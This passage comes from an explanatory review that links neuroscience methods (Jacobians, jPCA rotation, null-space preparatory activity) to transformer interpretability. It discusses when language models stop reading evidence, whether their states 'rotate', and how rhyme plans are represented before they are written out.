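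Blocking can also disrupt a model for reasons unrelated to the evidence. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) therefore includes controls that block other connections in the same layers. It blocks four consecutive layers at a time, as well as all layers. This can help locate a reading window, but it does not test what happens if reading stops permanently.

### Where reading ends and answers settle

*METER* (2026) allows a rough comparison with the settling layer. It tested Qwen3 4B, which has 36 layers, on questions about causes in a text, and blocked attention from the answer options to the evidence. Blocking this attention in layers 1 to 24 lowered accuracy on one task from 0.827 to 0.579. Blocking it from layer 25 to the end did not change accuracy on any of the three tasks. Layer 25 is also the Hard Decision Layer that Aravindan and Kejriwal found for this model.

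The match suggests that the model finishes reading just before its answer appears. But the experiment used only one cutoff, so it shows that reading ended by layer 24 but not how much earlier. Individual answers could also have changed in ways that cancelled out, leaving accuracy the same, and the last position may still have read the evidence directly.

A closer parallel to late clicks would be to leave contrary evidence in place and test whether the model still responds to it. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) did this with short stories about families, in which the model had to work out how two people were related. They changed one relationship in a story so that the model's answer changed, say from "brother" to "uncle". Then they ran the model on the changed story again, but replaced the last position's state at one layer with its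 state from the original story. The later layers could still read the changed relationship at the other positions. If the model still answered "brother", that evidence had arrived too late to change its answer.

Curth and colleagues scored the recovery on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model favours "brother" by 4 logits on the original story and "uncle" by 2 on the changed story, and the replacement makes it favour "brother" by 1, the score is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2), or 0.5. Models generally used more layers to combine information across tokens when the chain of relationships was longer. With the logit lens, they found that family words became highly probable about two thirds of the way through every model. This shows when the model had found the right kind of answer, which can be well before it settles on a specific one. The main replacement experiment used simpler stories than the logit lens did,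 so the two results don't show the order in which a model read an individual story and settled on its answer.

Wiegreffe and colleagues' experiment on Olmo 7B Instruct suggests that the last position takes in the decisive evidence a few layers before the answer becomes clearly readable. Replacing that position's state at layer 24 switched the answer, even though later layers could still attend to the original question. The logit lens showed the largest gains only at layers 26 and 29.

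A model can also spoil an answer by reading from earlier tokens for too many layers. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six models prompts such as "An animal that cannot fly is a", which models sometimes completed with "bird". From a chosen layer onward, they let the last position attend only to itself and to the first token, which carries no useful information. This also blocks information from reaching the last position through intermediate tokens. The table gives the percentage of 648 negated prompts for which each model preferred the correct answer out of two, using the best layer for each method.

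| Model | Normal run | Logit lens | Late attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5 | 53.6 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 55.7 | 59.6 | 64.2 |
| Gemma 2 | 49.7 | 59.7 | 66.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 45.2 | 61.6 | 65.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 54.0 | 61.6 | 68.7 |

Blocking late attention in Llama raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, so late attention must have changed the preferred answer on at least 17% of the prompts. In every model, the block worked best when it started past the halfway point, so the evidence cutoff for these prompts often lies in the second half of the network. Zhou and colleagues traced the errors to late attention heads that promote words associated with the negated phrase.

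Blocking attention also gave better answers than the logit lens in every model. The last position therefore already held useful information that the lens could not decode, and the remaining layers could turn it into an answer without reading any more of the prompt. Part of the improvement over the normal run may come from choosing the best layer after seeing the results. The logit lens benefits from the same choice, so this selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two methods.

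## Linear maps between states and the evidence for rotation

Blocking attention can show when the last position has received enough information from the prompt, but not what the remaining layers do to its state. Neuroscientists have a similar problem with circuits whose dynamics are too complicated to interpret directly, and they often approximate those dynamics with a matrix that is accurate only near one state. The matrix lets them work out whether a small change to the state will fade, persist, grow or rotate, and whether it will affect the choice. Researchers have recently calculated such matrices for language models and reported that the models' states rotate from layer to layer, as neural activity does in the motor cortex. The evidence for rotation is much weaker than it looks, but the matrices could still help show when a model's answer becomes fixed.

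### Approximating a circuit near a resting point

The two-attractor rule used above, x(t+1) = 1.4 x(t) − 0.4 x(t)³, has the derivative 1.4 − 1.2x². This equals 0.2 at the attractors and 1.4 at the boundary between them, the factors by which each step shrinks or enlarges a small deviation there. With many variables the derivative becomes a matrix, the Jacobian J. The entry in row i and column j is the change in variable i at the next step for a small change in variable j now. A small deviation d from a resting point then follows

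d(t+1) ≈ J d(t)

An eigenvector of J is a direction that J stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs, and each pair corresponds to a plane in which J rotates the deviation.

| Eigenvalue | Effect on a small deviation at each step |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Halves it |
| 1 | Leaves it as it is |
| 1.4 | Enlarges it by 40% |
| 0.78 ± 0.45i | Turns it by 30° and shrinks it by 10% |

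Researchers can rarely measure J in a brain, but they can calculate it for an artificial network whose weights they know. *Opening the Black Box* (David Sussillo and Omri Barak, 2013) describes a way to find the fixed points of a trained recurrent network, where its state would stay unchanged. A computer starts from many states that the network visits and searches nearby for points where the network's state changes as slowly as possible or not at all. It then calculates J at each point, and J's eigenvalues show whether the point is an attractor, a saddle or part of a line attractor.

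### How a network can ignore irrelevant evidence

*Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013) uses fixed points to explain how monkeys ignore irrelevant evidence. A cue told the monkey whether to report the colour or the motion of the dots, while the team recorded from 388 single neurons and 1,014 small clusters in and around the frontal eye field. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues later refitted these recordings.

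Motion evidence moved the population state under both cues. Strong irrelevant motion moved the state further than moderate relevant motion did, yet the irrelevant motion had almost no effect on the choice. Other brain areas therefore seemed unlikely to have filtered out the irrelevant motion before it reached this population. The colour evidence supported the same conclusion in one monkey and was ambiguous in the other.

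To find a mechanism, Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a version of the task, specifying only the correct answers. They then switched off the evidence and searched for fixed points. For each cue, they found a row of fixed points that approximated a line attractor. The stable points at its two ends corresponded to the two choices. Evidence pushed the state off the line. When the evidence stopped, the state returned to the line, but at a new position if the evidence had been relevant.

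A small invented system shows how this can happen. While the cue is "motion", it follows

choice(t+1) = choice(t) + motion(t)

motion(t+1) = 0.5 motion(t)

colour(t+1) = 0.5 colour(t)

The table follows two pushes of size 1, one along the motion axis and one along the colour axis.

| Steps after the push | Motion push: choice | Motion push: motion | Colour push: choice | Colour push: colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
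| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Eventually | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The final position on the choice axis is the push's choice component plus twice its motion component, and the colour component has no effect. Mante and colleagues call such a set of weights, here (1, 2, 0), a selection vector. When the cue changes to "colour", their network moves to a different line attractor, where J has a different selection vector. In the invented system it might become (1, 0, 2). The evidence still arrives along the same directions, but now only the colour evidence moves the state along the line.

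This works only because the matrix is non-normal. With a normal matrix, a push at right angles to the choice axis could never move the state along that axis. Non-normality also explains why the motion push doubles in size although no eigenvalue is greater than 1. A decoder that reads only the choice axis would miss the motion push at first, because the push has no component along that axis yet, even though its effect on the choice is already determined.

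Researchers have not settled whether the monkeys' brains use this mechanism. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues found that modest changes in the inputs could explain the same recordings. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* (2025) also discusses how hard it is to distinguish a changed selection vector from changed sensory input with existing data.

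In the network, the state stayed displaced along the motion and colour axes for as long as the evidence lasted, but in the monkeys the displacement faded before the dots disappeared. Mante and colleagues suggest that sensory input to the prefrontal cortex weakens once the monkey has committed to a choice. This fits the change that Luo and colleagues later found in rats, but the fading was seen only in an average over trials.

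### Finding rotation with jPCA

A complex pair of eigenvalues implies rotation, and researchers have looked for rotation directly in neural recordings. Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues introduced jPCA for this purpose in *Neural population dynamics during reaching* (2012). They applied it to 469 neurons from the motor and premotor cortex of four monkeys, and to further simultaneous recordings from two of them. The monkeys made between 27 and 108 kinds of reaching movement.

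The method starts with each neuron's firing rate, averaged over repeated trials of the same reach. By default it also subtracts the neuron's average over all reaches, so that only differences between reaches remain. Principal component analysis (PCA) then reduces the population state to the six combinations of neurons that vary most. Next, jPCA fits the equation

dx/dt = M x

where x is the six-number state and M is skew-symmetric, which means that flipping M across its diagonal reverses the sign of every entry. Such a matrix can produce only rotation. In two dimensions the equation becomes

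dx₁/dt = −ω x₂

dx₂/dt = ω x₁

so the state always moves at right angles to the line that joins it to the origin, and ω sets how fast it circles. In six dimensions M describes up to three such planes. The last step is to plot the data in the plane with the fastest fitted rotation.

The method always returns a plane, however weak the rotation in the data. Researchers therefore also need to check how well the skew-symmetric matrix predicts the motion, and compare that with how well an unconstrained matrix does and with the results on control data.

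Churchland and colleagues examined 200 milliseconds of activity from the start of the movement-related response. The states rotated in the same direction for all reaches, including those in opposite directions and those that curved in opposite ways. The leading plane contained 28% of the variance on average. Usually two or three planes had rotation, at different frequencies, and together they contained 50% to 70% of the variance. The activity of simulated neurons that simply encoded the hand's velocity did not rotate consistently, and neither did the activity of the monkeys' muscles.

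### A mechanism for movement

The rotation lasted only about one to one and a half cycles, and the reaches were not rhythmic. Churchland and colleagues proposed that the motor cortex builds muscle commands from brief rotations. In their model, the sum of one fast and one slow rotation reproduced the activity of a shoulder muscle with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. The frequencies stayed the same for all reaches, while the sizes and starting angles of the rotations varied. The state before the movement set those sizes and angles, so in this model preparatory activity (discussed below) helps produce the movement.

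Rotation was thus a proposed mechanism for generating a movement, not a marker of choice. Neural activity rotates in the same direction whether a monkey reaches left or right. The choice is reflected in the state from which the rotation starts, and the monkey knew its target before the rotation began.

*Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making* (Aoi, Mante and Pillow, 2020) reports that prefrontal activity during a decision first accumulates evidence along a straight line and then enters a phase with rotational dynamics. If the switch between phases came at the moment of commitment, rotation could help show when the decision was made, but this would not show that rotation produced it.

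### Sequences and smoothness can look like rotation

Suppose one neuron's firing follows a sine wave and another's follows a cosine wave. If we plot one against the other, we get a circle. The circle shows that one neuron peaks a quarter of a cycle before the other, but it doesn't show what causes the lag.

Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, found that neurons peaking in sequence were enough to explain the rotation. In the recordings of Churchland and colleagues, 218 neurons reached their peak firing rates in roughly the same order for all 108 reaches. Lebedev and colleagues simulated 218 neurons whose activity was unrelated to movement. Each neuron's firing rate rose and fell once, peaking 1 millisecond after the previous neuron's, with a random peak height for each reach. jPCA returned circles once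 the whole sequence started earlier for some reaches than for others, but the circles disappeared when all the neurons peaked together.

The simulation also showed a weakness in Churchland and colleagues' control, in which they shuffled the data and checked that jPCA no longer found rotation. When Lebedev and colleagues shuffled the reaches separately for each neuron, the sequence remained and the principal components still traced clear curves, but jPCA returned noise. Shuffling had made the population's response nearly identical for every reach, so subtracting the average left almost nothing to fit. The circles reappeared after they delayed the activity by 100 milliseconds for half of the reaches. A failed jPCA fit on shuffled data is therefore weak evidence that the original rotation was special.

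PCA can also produce oscillating components from data that don't oscillate. Maxwell Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) shows that this happens when the data are smooth or differ only by shifts in time. When activity changes smoothly, its similarity at two moments depends mainly on the time between them. The principal components of such data look like sine waves of increasing frequency, and plotting one against another gives an arc or a loop.

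Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham proposed a stricter control in 2017, before either criticism. It tests whether the recordings have more structure than random data with the same covariances across times, neurons and conditions. Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev report in *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* (2024) that this control confirmed that the structure was not a by-product of simpler features.

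In *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021) applied the control to an artificial network that held a simulated arm in place. A skew-symmetric matrix explained 55% of the network's motion, compared with a median of 27% for the random data. The network clearly passes, but smoothness and shared patterns alone can account for about half of an apparently good fit. An orderly sequence of firing might also pass, because the random data do not preserve the order in which particular neurons reach their peaks.

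Kuzmina and colleagues analysed several sets of recordings and concluded that rotation and travelling waves, in which activity sweeps through a population in a fixed order, are typically the same phenomenon. The rotation can still be real, because a circuit that generates a sequence is also a dynamical system, and the sequence might well drive the muscles. But researchers cannot identify the mechanism from a circle in a plot. Kuzmina and colleagues add that researchers have no agreed definition of rotational dynamics and often judge by eye whether it is present.

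### Rotation without recurrence, and movement without rotation

Many neuroscientists took rotation as a sign that the motor cortex generates its activity through its own recurrent connections. Kalidindi and colleagues tested this by removing the recurrent connections from their network and retraining it. The network's activity still rotated, so delayed feedback from the simulated arm was enough to produce rotation. In monkeys that corrected for a push on the arm, activity rotated in both the motor cortex and the somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the body.

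Motor cortex activity also lacks strong rotation during some movements. *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp* (Suresh, Goodman and colleagues, 2020) studied monkeys that kept their arms still while a robot brought objects to their hands. As the monkeys shaped their hands to grasp, rotation was weak or absent, and even an unconstrained linear model predicted the activity much less well than during reaching.

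LFADS, a more flexible method, gave the same result. It is a neural network that cleans up recordings by assuming that a dynamical system produced them. It raised the share of reaching movement that a decoder could explain from 57% to 93%, but helped very little with grasping. Suresh and colleagues suggest that grasping may depend more on input from other brain areas, but they could not rule out dynamics too complex to detect in their sample of neurons.

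Rotation is a poor guide to whether a system has recurrent connections. Networks without them can show rotation, and the motor cortex, which has many, does not always show it. Finding rotation across a transformer's layers would not by itself mean that the transformer resembles a cortical circuit.

### Counting turns in Llama

Fernando and Guitchounts looked for rotation in individual units of Llama 3.1 8B. They plotted each unit's activation at the 64 half-layers against its gradient, the rate at which it changes from one half-layer to the next. To count the turns in each path, they added up its changes in direction and divided by a full turn. The average was 10.74 turns per unit, compared with about zero when they shuffled the order of the layers. They compare the paths to unstable periodic orbits, which are loops that a system follows for a while without settling into them.

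But almost any fluctuating signal circles when plotted against its own gradient. While the gradient is positive, the activation has to rise, so the point moves to the right in the upper half of the plot. While the gradient is negative, the point moves to the left in the lower half. A signal that goes up and down therefore travels clockwise, whatever makes it fluctuate. (The printed formula gives clockwise turns a minus sign, so 10.74 is presumably a magnitude.)

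The number of turns means little, because even unrelated random activations can produce more turns than Llama's. If the activations at the 64 half-layers are independent random numbers, nothing connects one layer to the next. But when the gradient at each point is half the difference between the two neighbouring values, the path still turns clockwise by roughly a quarter turn per step, which adds up to about 15 turns over the 64 half-layers.

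The same calculation casts doubt on the control. Shuffled activations behave much like independent random numbers, so they should also make many turns if the gradients are recalculated from the shuffled order. The control's average is near zero, which suggests that Fernando and Guitchounts calculated the gradients first and then shuffled the pairs. That breaks the link between a value and its gradient, so the turns would disappear even if they had no significance. The control also removes every other kind of order along with rotation, including the smooth growth of activations with depth. A fairer control would use random signals as smooth as the real ones and calculate their gradients in the same way.

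The measure also differs from the one used in the motor cortex. jPCA tests for two different patterns across the population, one lagging the other by about a quarter of a cycle. The monkeys' muscle activity rose and fell repeatedly but failed that test, even though each muscle's activity would circle if plotted against its own gradient.

A similar problem affects a claim about the token clock. In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) recorded the final-layer states of two Llama models as they wrote out their reasoning. The cosine similarity between one step (the change from one state to the next) and the following step was about −0.4 in every subject and at both model sizes, and Anderson describes reasoning as inherently oscillatory. But successive steps between independent states would have a similarity of −0.5, because each state is the end of one step and the start of the next. The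 result shows that states vary a lot from token to token, which can happen without oscillation.

### Calculating the layer Jacobians

In a transformer, each layer has its own Jacobian:

J_l = I + ∂f_l/∂h(l)

The identity matrix, I, appears because the layer adds its update to the existing vector. The other term describes how the update changes when the vector changes. Researchers can calculate J_l at any state the model passes through, so they do not need a fixed point.

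Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, calculated these matrices for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using the last token of 1,000 texts. They passed each state through the layer with no other tokens present. The matrices therefore describe how the layer transforms a vector by itself, and leave out how changing the vector would alter what the layer retrieves from the rest of the text.

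They measured how much the 64 input directions to which a layer responds most strongly overlap with the 64 output directions it produces most strongly. This overlap, which they call self-alignment, is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for random directions. In Llama, it rose from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29. A separate measure of non-normality, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.91 to 0.47. The early layers are thus strongly non-normal, and the late ones are closer to symmetric.

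Much of the late symmetry comes from the identity matrix. When Fernando and Guitchounts removed it, the overlap stayed below about 0.20 at every layer. The updates themselves are non-normal at every layer, but in late layers they respond less strongly to changes in the state, so the unchanged copy of the vector dominates. In Llama, the growth of the residual stream probably contributes, because a change of a given length is smaller relative to a longer vector.

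For OLMo, they could compare the trained model with the same model before training.

| Self-alignment | Layers 0–4 | Layers 5–19 | Layers 20–31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| OLMo, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Llama, trained | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |

The late layers are nearly symmetric before training, so training did not create that symmetry. Training did make the early and middle layers more non-normal. Comparing the trained model with an untrained one is useful, and neuroscientists cannot do the same because nobody can record the same cortex with random connections.

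### Complex eigenvalues are the normal case

About 98% of the eigenvalues of the averaged Jacobians were complex. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that trained transformers pass information through rotating planes at every depth and describe the early layers as dominated by rotation.

The paper gives no random baseline for its finding that 98% of the eigenvalues are complex, which is about what one would expect of a large matrix with no particular symmetry. A matrix of size n filled with independent Gaussian numbers has on average about √(2n/π) real eigenvalues. For n = 4,096, the size of the Llama and OLMo matrices, that is about 51, so nearly 99% are complex. Adding the identity matrix shifts every eigenvalue by 1, so the complex ones stay complex.

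The word "rotation" is also used differently here, to mean redirection. Llama's early layers respond to some directions and write into others, as in the invented system where a push along the motion direction moved the choice. These layers score up to 0.91 on the measure of non-normality, whereas a matrix that only rotates is normal and would score 0. Redirection need not bring a state back to where it was.

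States would circle as they do in the motor cortex only if successive layers turned them in the same plane. A pair of eigenvalues 1 ± 0.1i turns a vector by 5.7°, which would add up to half a turn over 32 layers if the plane stayed the same. Fernando and Guitchounts measured a related quantity, the overlap between the main output directions of one layer and the main input directions of the next. The overlap was almost exactly at the level of chance in Llama and twice that level, which is still small, in trained OLMo. This result gives no sign of coordination from layer to layer, although the directions measured are not the planes of rotation themselves.

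### A funnel through the layers

To follow a small push through the whole model, Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians together. The product from layer l to the last of 32 layers is

P_l = J_31 … J_(l+1) J_l

They summarised each product by its effective rank, roughly the number of directions that share most of the output. The effective rank is 2 if two directions each account for half of the squared output, and 1.4 if one accounts for 90% and the other for 10%.

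| Model | Effective rank, last layer only | Effective rank, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 436 | 6.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 4,006 | 326 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | – | 42 |

In Llama, small perturbations of all kinds at the first layer mostly end up in about seven directions. Part of this narrowing comes from multiplying many matrices, since the untrained OLMo also narrows from 4,006 directions to 326. Training then reduces the number of directions for the full product about eightfold.

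The narrowing depends on non-normality. Fernando and Guitchounts split each averaged Jacobian into a part that holds its eigenvalues and a part that makes it non-normal. Removing the non-normal part raised Llama's effective rank from 7.1 to 45.4, and doubling that part lowered the rank to 2.5. Replacing the non-normal part with random numbers of the same total size raised the rank to 216, so the narrowing depends on the part's trained structure as well as its size.

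The funnel describes how pushes spread over directions, not whether the answer can still change, so the narrowing from many possible states to few outcomes doesn't establish that the model has made a decision. One of the seven directions could separate "Springfield" from "Chicago", and then an early push would be especially good at changing the answer. Effective rank depends on each direction's share of the total effect, so a direction with a small share may still have a large effect if the total is large. Fernando and Guitchounts also used ordinary Wikipedia text, which gave the model no question to answer.

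### One linear map for every layer

Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, instead fitted a single matrix to all the layers. Koopman theory describes a nonlinear system by how functions of its state evolve. This evolution is always linear but can require infinitely many dimensions. Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) is a practical approximation that uses many pairs of successive states to find the matrix A that best predicts the later state from the earlier one. Unlike a Jacobian, which is accurate near one state, A is an average over many prompts and layers.

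They fitted one matrix for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, using 100 questions per subject. In Qwen2.5 3B, which has 36 layers, the predicted state at the next layer was off by 18% of the state's length on average. By their measure, the matrix explained about 99% of the variance in the interior layers, 73% at the last step and none at the first. The six other Qwen and Llama models they tested showed a similar pattern.

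Most of that accuracy comes from the similarity between successive states. On five subjects, the fitted matrix had an average error of 0.190, compared with 0.245 for predicting no change. Kayal and Dashti calculate explained variance as 1 minus the squared error, which converts these averages to roughly 0.96 for the matrix and 0.94 for predicting no change. The matrix does capture some of the transformation, since it cuts the error by about 22%, but a figure of 99% makes the layers sound more uniform than the evidence shows.

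The main directions of each matrix also identified the subject. When Kayal and Dashti fitted two matrices to separate halves of a subject's questions, the matrices' main directions matched in 97% of subjects, compared with 2% expected by chance. They note that they did not test whether the average state for each subject would identify the subject equally well. They also did not intervene on the directions, so the model may not use them.

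A matrix can fit the states well overall and still miss a decision completely. Suppose a state has length 100 and the part that separates two answers has length 5. That part makes up 0.25% of the squared length, so a matrix could explain 99% of the variance and get the answer wrong every time. A single matrix for all layers also cannot show a change of regime like the one in the rats, because it applies the same rule at every layer. Kayal and Dashti suggest fitting separate matrices to blocks of layers, which could reveal such a change.

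### Following the difference between two answers

Neither project related its matrices to a choice, but the same tools could do so. The final margin between two answers, m, depends on the last layer's state, and through it on the state at every earlier layer. Let g(l) be the list of numbers that give the change in m for a small change in each entry of h(l). These lists follow from one another backwards through the layers:

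g(l) = J_lᵀ g(l+1)

The superscript T means that the rows and columns of J_l are swapped. A small push d at layer l then changes the final margin by g(l) · d. This makes g(l) the transformer's counterpart of the selection vector, because it determines which pushes will affect the choice. Researchers could get g(l) at every layer from one backward pass, the calculation used in training, without computing the full matrices.

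The logit lens reads each layer along the fixed direction w_a − w_b, which would be right if later layers only copied the state. The near-symmetric late layers come closest to copying it. In the non-normal early layers, the direction that affects the answer may be very different from the one the lens reads.

The length of g(l) indicates how easily the answer could still change. If the linear approximation held, the smallest push that would flip the answer would be the margin divided by that length. In the invented example below, the final margin is 2.

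| Layer | Length of the state | Length of g(l) | Push needed to flip the answer | Push as a share of the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 1.0 | 2 | 20% |
| 16 | 20 | 0.5 | 4 | 20% |
| 24 | 50 | 0.1 | 20 | 40% |

Relative to the length of the state, the answer is as hard to change at layer 8 as at layer 16. Changing it at layer 16 takes twice as large a perturbation, but the state is also twice as long. The answer becomes more robust in relative terms only at layer 24.

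The push that most easily flips an answer may be one that no prompt would produce, so a better test of commitment would use realistic evidence. Researchers could take two versions of a story that differ in one relationship, like those of Curth and colleagues, and record the difference e(l) between the model's states for them at each layer l. If g(l) · e(l) is large at layer 10 and close to zero at layer 20, while the margin stays high, the later layers no longer turn that kind of evidence into a change of answer. Researchers could also calculate this quantity for the states at the evidence's own tokens, to show whether information from those tokens can still change the answer at the last position. This requires calculating the Jacobians with the whole prompt present, because the evidence reaches the last position through attention.

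Like the evidence cutoff, a fall in this sensitivity could reflect the model's fixed architecture rather than a decision, so researchers would again have to compare prompts with stronger and weaker evidence. The fall would be a more convincing sign of a decision if evidence for the favoured answer and evidence against it both lost their effect.

The linear approximation can also make a choice look more final than it is. When the two-attractor system is at rest at +1, the Jacobians predict that a push of 1.2 towards the other choice will shrink to about 0.00002 after seven steps, but the push actually flips the choice. A Jacobian measures the basin's steepness at the current state but not the distance to the basin's edge, so researchers would also have to try pushes large enough to reach the other answer.

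## Detecting a plan before it is expressed

Most of the readouts described so far are applied when the model is about to give its answer. But an animal can prepare a movement well before it moves, and a language model writing a couplet might choose the rhyme before it starts the second line. Preparatory activity in the motor cortex mostly avoids the patterns that drive the muscles, so a decoder that reads only those patterns can miss it. A decoder can miss a model's plan for the same reason, or because it reads only the last position and the plan is represented at an earlier token. Researchers have found rhymes represented ahead of time in several models and have changed them, but they have not yet shown that a model was committed to one.

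### Preparing a movement without making it

In a delayed-reach task, a monkey sees its target but has to hold still until a go cue. Neurons in the motor cortex change their firing during the wait, while the arm muscles stay quiet. *Cortical activity in the null space* (Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues, 2014) found that these changes in firing cancel out at the level of the muscles. The standard explanation had been that preparatory activity is the same activity that produces the movement, but too weak to move the arm.

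Two neurons are enough to show how this works. Suppose both excite the same muscle equally, and the muscle responds to their combined firing rate above a resting total of 40 spikes per second:

drive = r1 + r2 − 40

| State | Neuron 1 (r1) | Neuron 2 (r2) | Drive to the muscle | r1 − r2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Preparing reach A | 30 | 10 | 0 | +20 |
| Preparing reach B | 10 | 30 | 0 | −20 |
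| Making reach A | 40 | 20 | 20 | +20 |

During preparation both neurons change their firing by half, but the muscle receives the same drive as at rest. The direction (1, −1) is output-null because changes along it don't affect the output, while (1, 1) is output-potent because changes along it do. A decoder that adds the two rates, as the muscle does, cannot distinguish either preparation from rest, but one that subtracts them identifies the reach before it begins. Larger populations have more output-null directions. If 100 neurons drive three muscles, at least 97 independent directions are output-null.

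To test the idea, Kaufman and colleagues fitted weights that predicted muscle activity from cortical activity during the movement, then applied the same weights to cortical activity during the delay. The predicted muscle activity was very small. They also found evidence that the same mechanism limits how much of the premotor cortex's preparatory activity reaches the primary motor cortex.

In *Commentary: Cortical activity in the null space*, Lebedev (2017) notes that the result conflicts with older work by Georgopoulos and colleagues, in which a similar weighted sum pointed towards the coming movement during the delay. The monkeys had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen until the go cue in the newer experiment, but not in the older one. Since gaze affects neurons in both areas, eye position could have distorted either result. Lebedev adds that weights from a regression need not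 match real connections between neurons and muscles. This second problem does not arise in a transformer, because researchers know the output weights exactly.

### Different patterns for preparation and movement

Preparation seems to avoid more than the few directions that drive the muscles. Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in another during reaches to eight targets. They ran PCA separately on 300 milliseconds of preparation and 300 milliseconds around the movement, kept the ten leading components of each, and calculated

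alignment = V(movement components) / V(preparatory components)

where V is the share of the preparatory activity's variance that a set of components captures. If the preparatory components capture 90% of it and the movement components 9%, the alignment is 0.1. In both monkeys the alignment was close to zero, and lower than for random directions within the space that the neurons' activity occupied. Most neurons were active in both periods, so preparation and movement use the same cells in different combinations.

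A linear decoder could still use the preparatory state, before the go cue, to predict the state 100 milliseconds after the movement began, with an R² of 0.95 in one monkey and 0.97 in the other. Activity flowed from the preparatory directions into the movement directions just before the arm moved, then began the rotation that jPCA detects. Elsayed and colleagues warn that a readout based on one period may therefore fail in the other.

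Not every motor area works like this. Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, studied a part of the frontal eye fields that helps the eyes follow a moving object. Preparatory firing there predicted the coming movement, contrary to the null-space account, and the population's activity reorganised only partly between preparation and movement. They propose that this area controls how strongly the eyes respond to visual motion, so it can be active without moving the eyes when there is no motion to respond to.

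The logit lens is a readout aligned with the output. For a choice between two words, it reads one direction in a state with thousands of entries. Apart from the effect of normalisation, every direction at right angles to that one is null, meaning that changes along it don't affect the choice. Across the whole vocabulary, however, almost any change to the state will alter some token's score, since Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 128,256 tokens and only 4,096 entries per state. But a model that has planned to end a line with "rabbit" must first write the words before it, so it has to hold the plan in a form that does not make "rabbit" the next word. The logit lens may not detect the plan in that form.

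### A rhyme at the line break

In 2025, Anthropic researchers looked for such a plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a separately trained network that stands in for the model's MLPs and represents their activity as a large set of features. Only a few features are active at any moment, and ideally each corresponds to a single concept.

After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the first word of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead. The edit changed the last word and the words leading up to it, since the model dropped the comparison with an animal.

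They then suppressed both candidates and injected a feature for "green", which raised the probability of "green" as the last word only when they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 other poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. They found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they examined for natural plans. The CLT may have missed some plans, or the model may not always make one.

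These edits show that later words depend on the model's activations at the line break, which decoding alone can't show. They don't show that the model had settled on a word, because two candidates were active at once and the researchers could replace both.

### Planning forward and planning backward

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, call an internal representation a plan only if it meets two conditions. It must cause the model to produce a particular word or concept later (forward planning) and to write a context in which that word fits (backward planning). Being able to decode a future word is not enough, because a model counting 2, 4, 6 has predictable next numbers but needs no plan to produce them. The second condition excludes cases like "The capital of Texas is", where a model may represent "Austin" early but would probably write "is" anyway.

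The simplest test used the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should continue with "an" if the next word will be "accountant". Of the five Qwen3 models examined in detail, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably chose "an" when the sentence required it, and the two smallest always chose "a". In the 14B model, features for the planned noun were active before the article. Switching such features off made a correct "an" less likely, and multiplying their activations by five made "an" much more likely where a model had failed to choose it. So the larger models plan at least one word ahead.

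Couplets gave a weaker result. In the larger models, features at the end of the first line represented its sound. Near the end of the second line, features that detect an approaching line ending caused attention to retrieve that sound from the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the original sound at the end of the first line and amplified a new one, the 8B and 14B models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhymes in the 14B model.

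To check for backward planning, they removed the last word from these second lines and had the model complete them while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about as often in lines originally written without steering as in lines written with it. The earlier words in the steered lines had therefore done little to prepare for the rhyme.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reach a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's states over lines that ended in one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference to the state at a single token. This changed Gemma 2 9B's output from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

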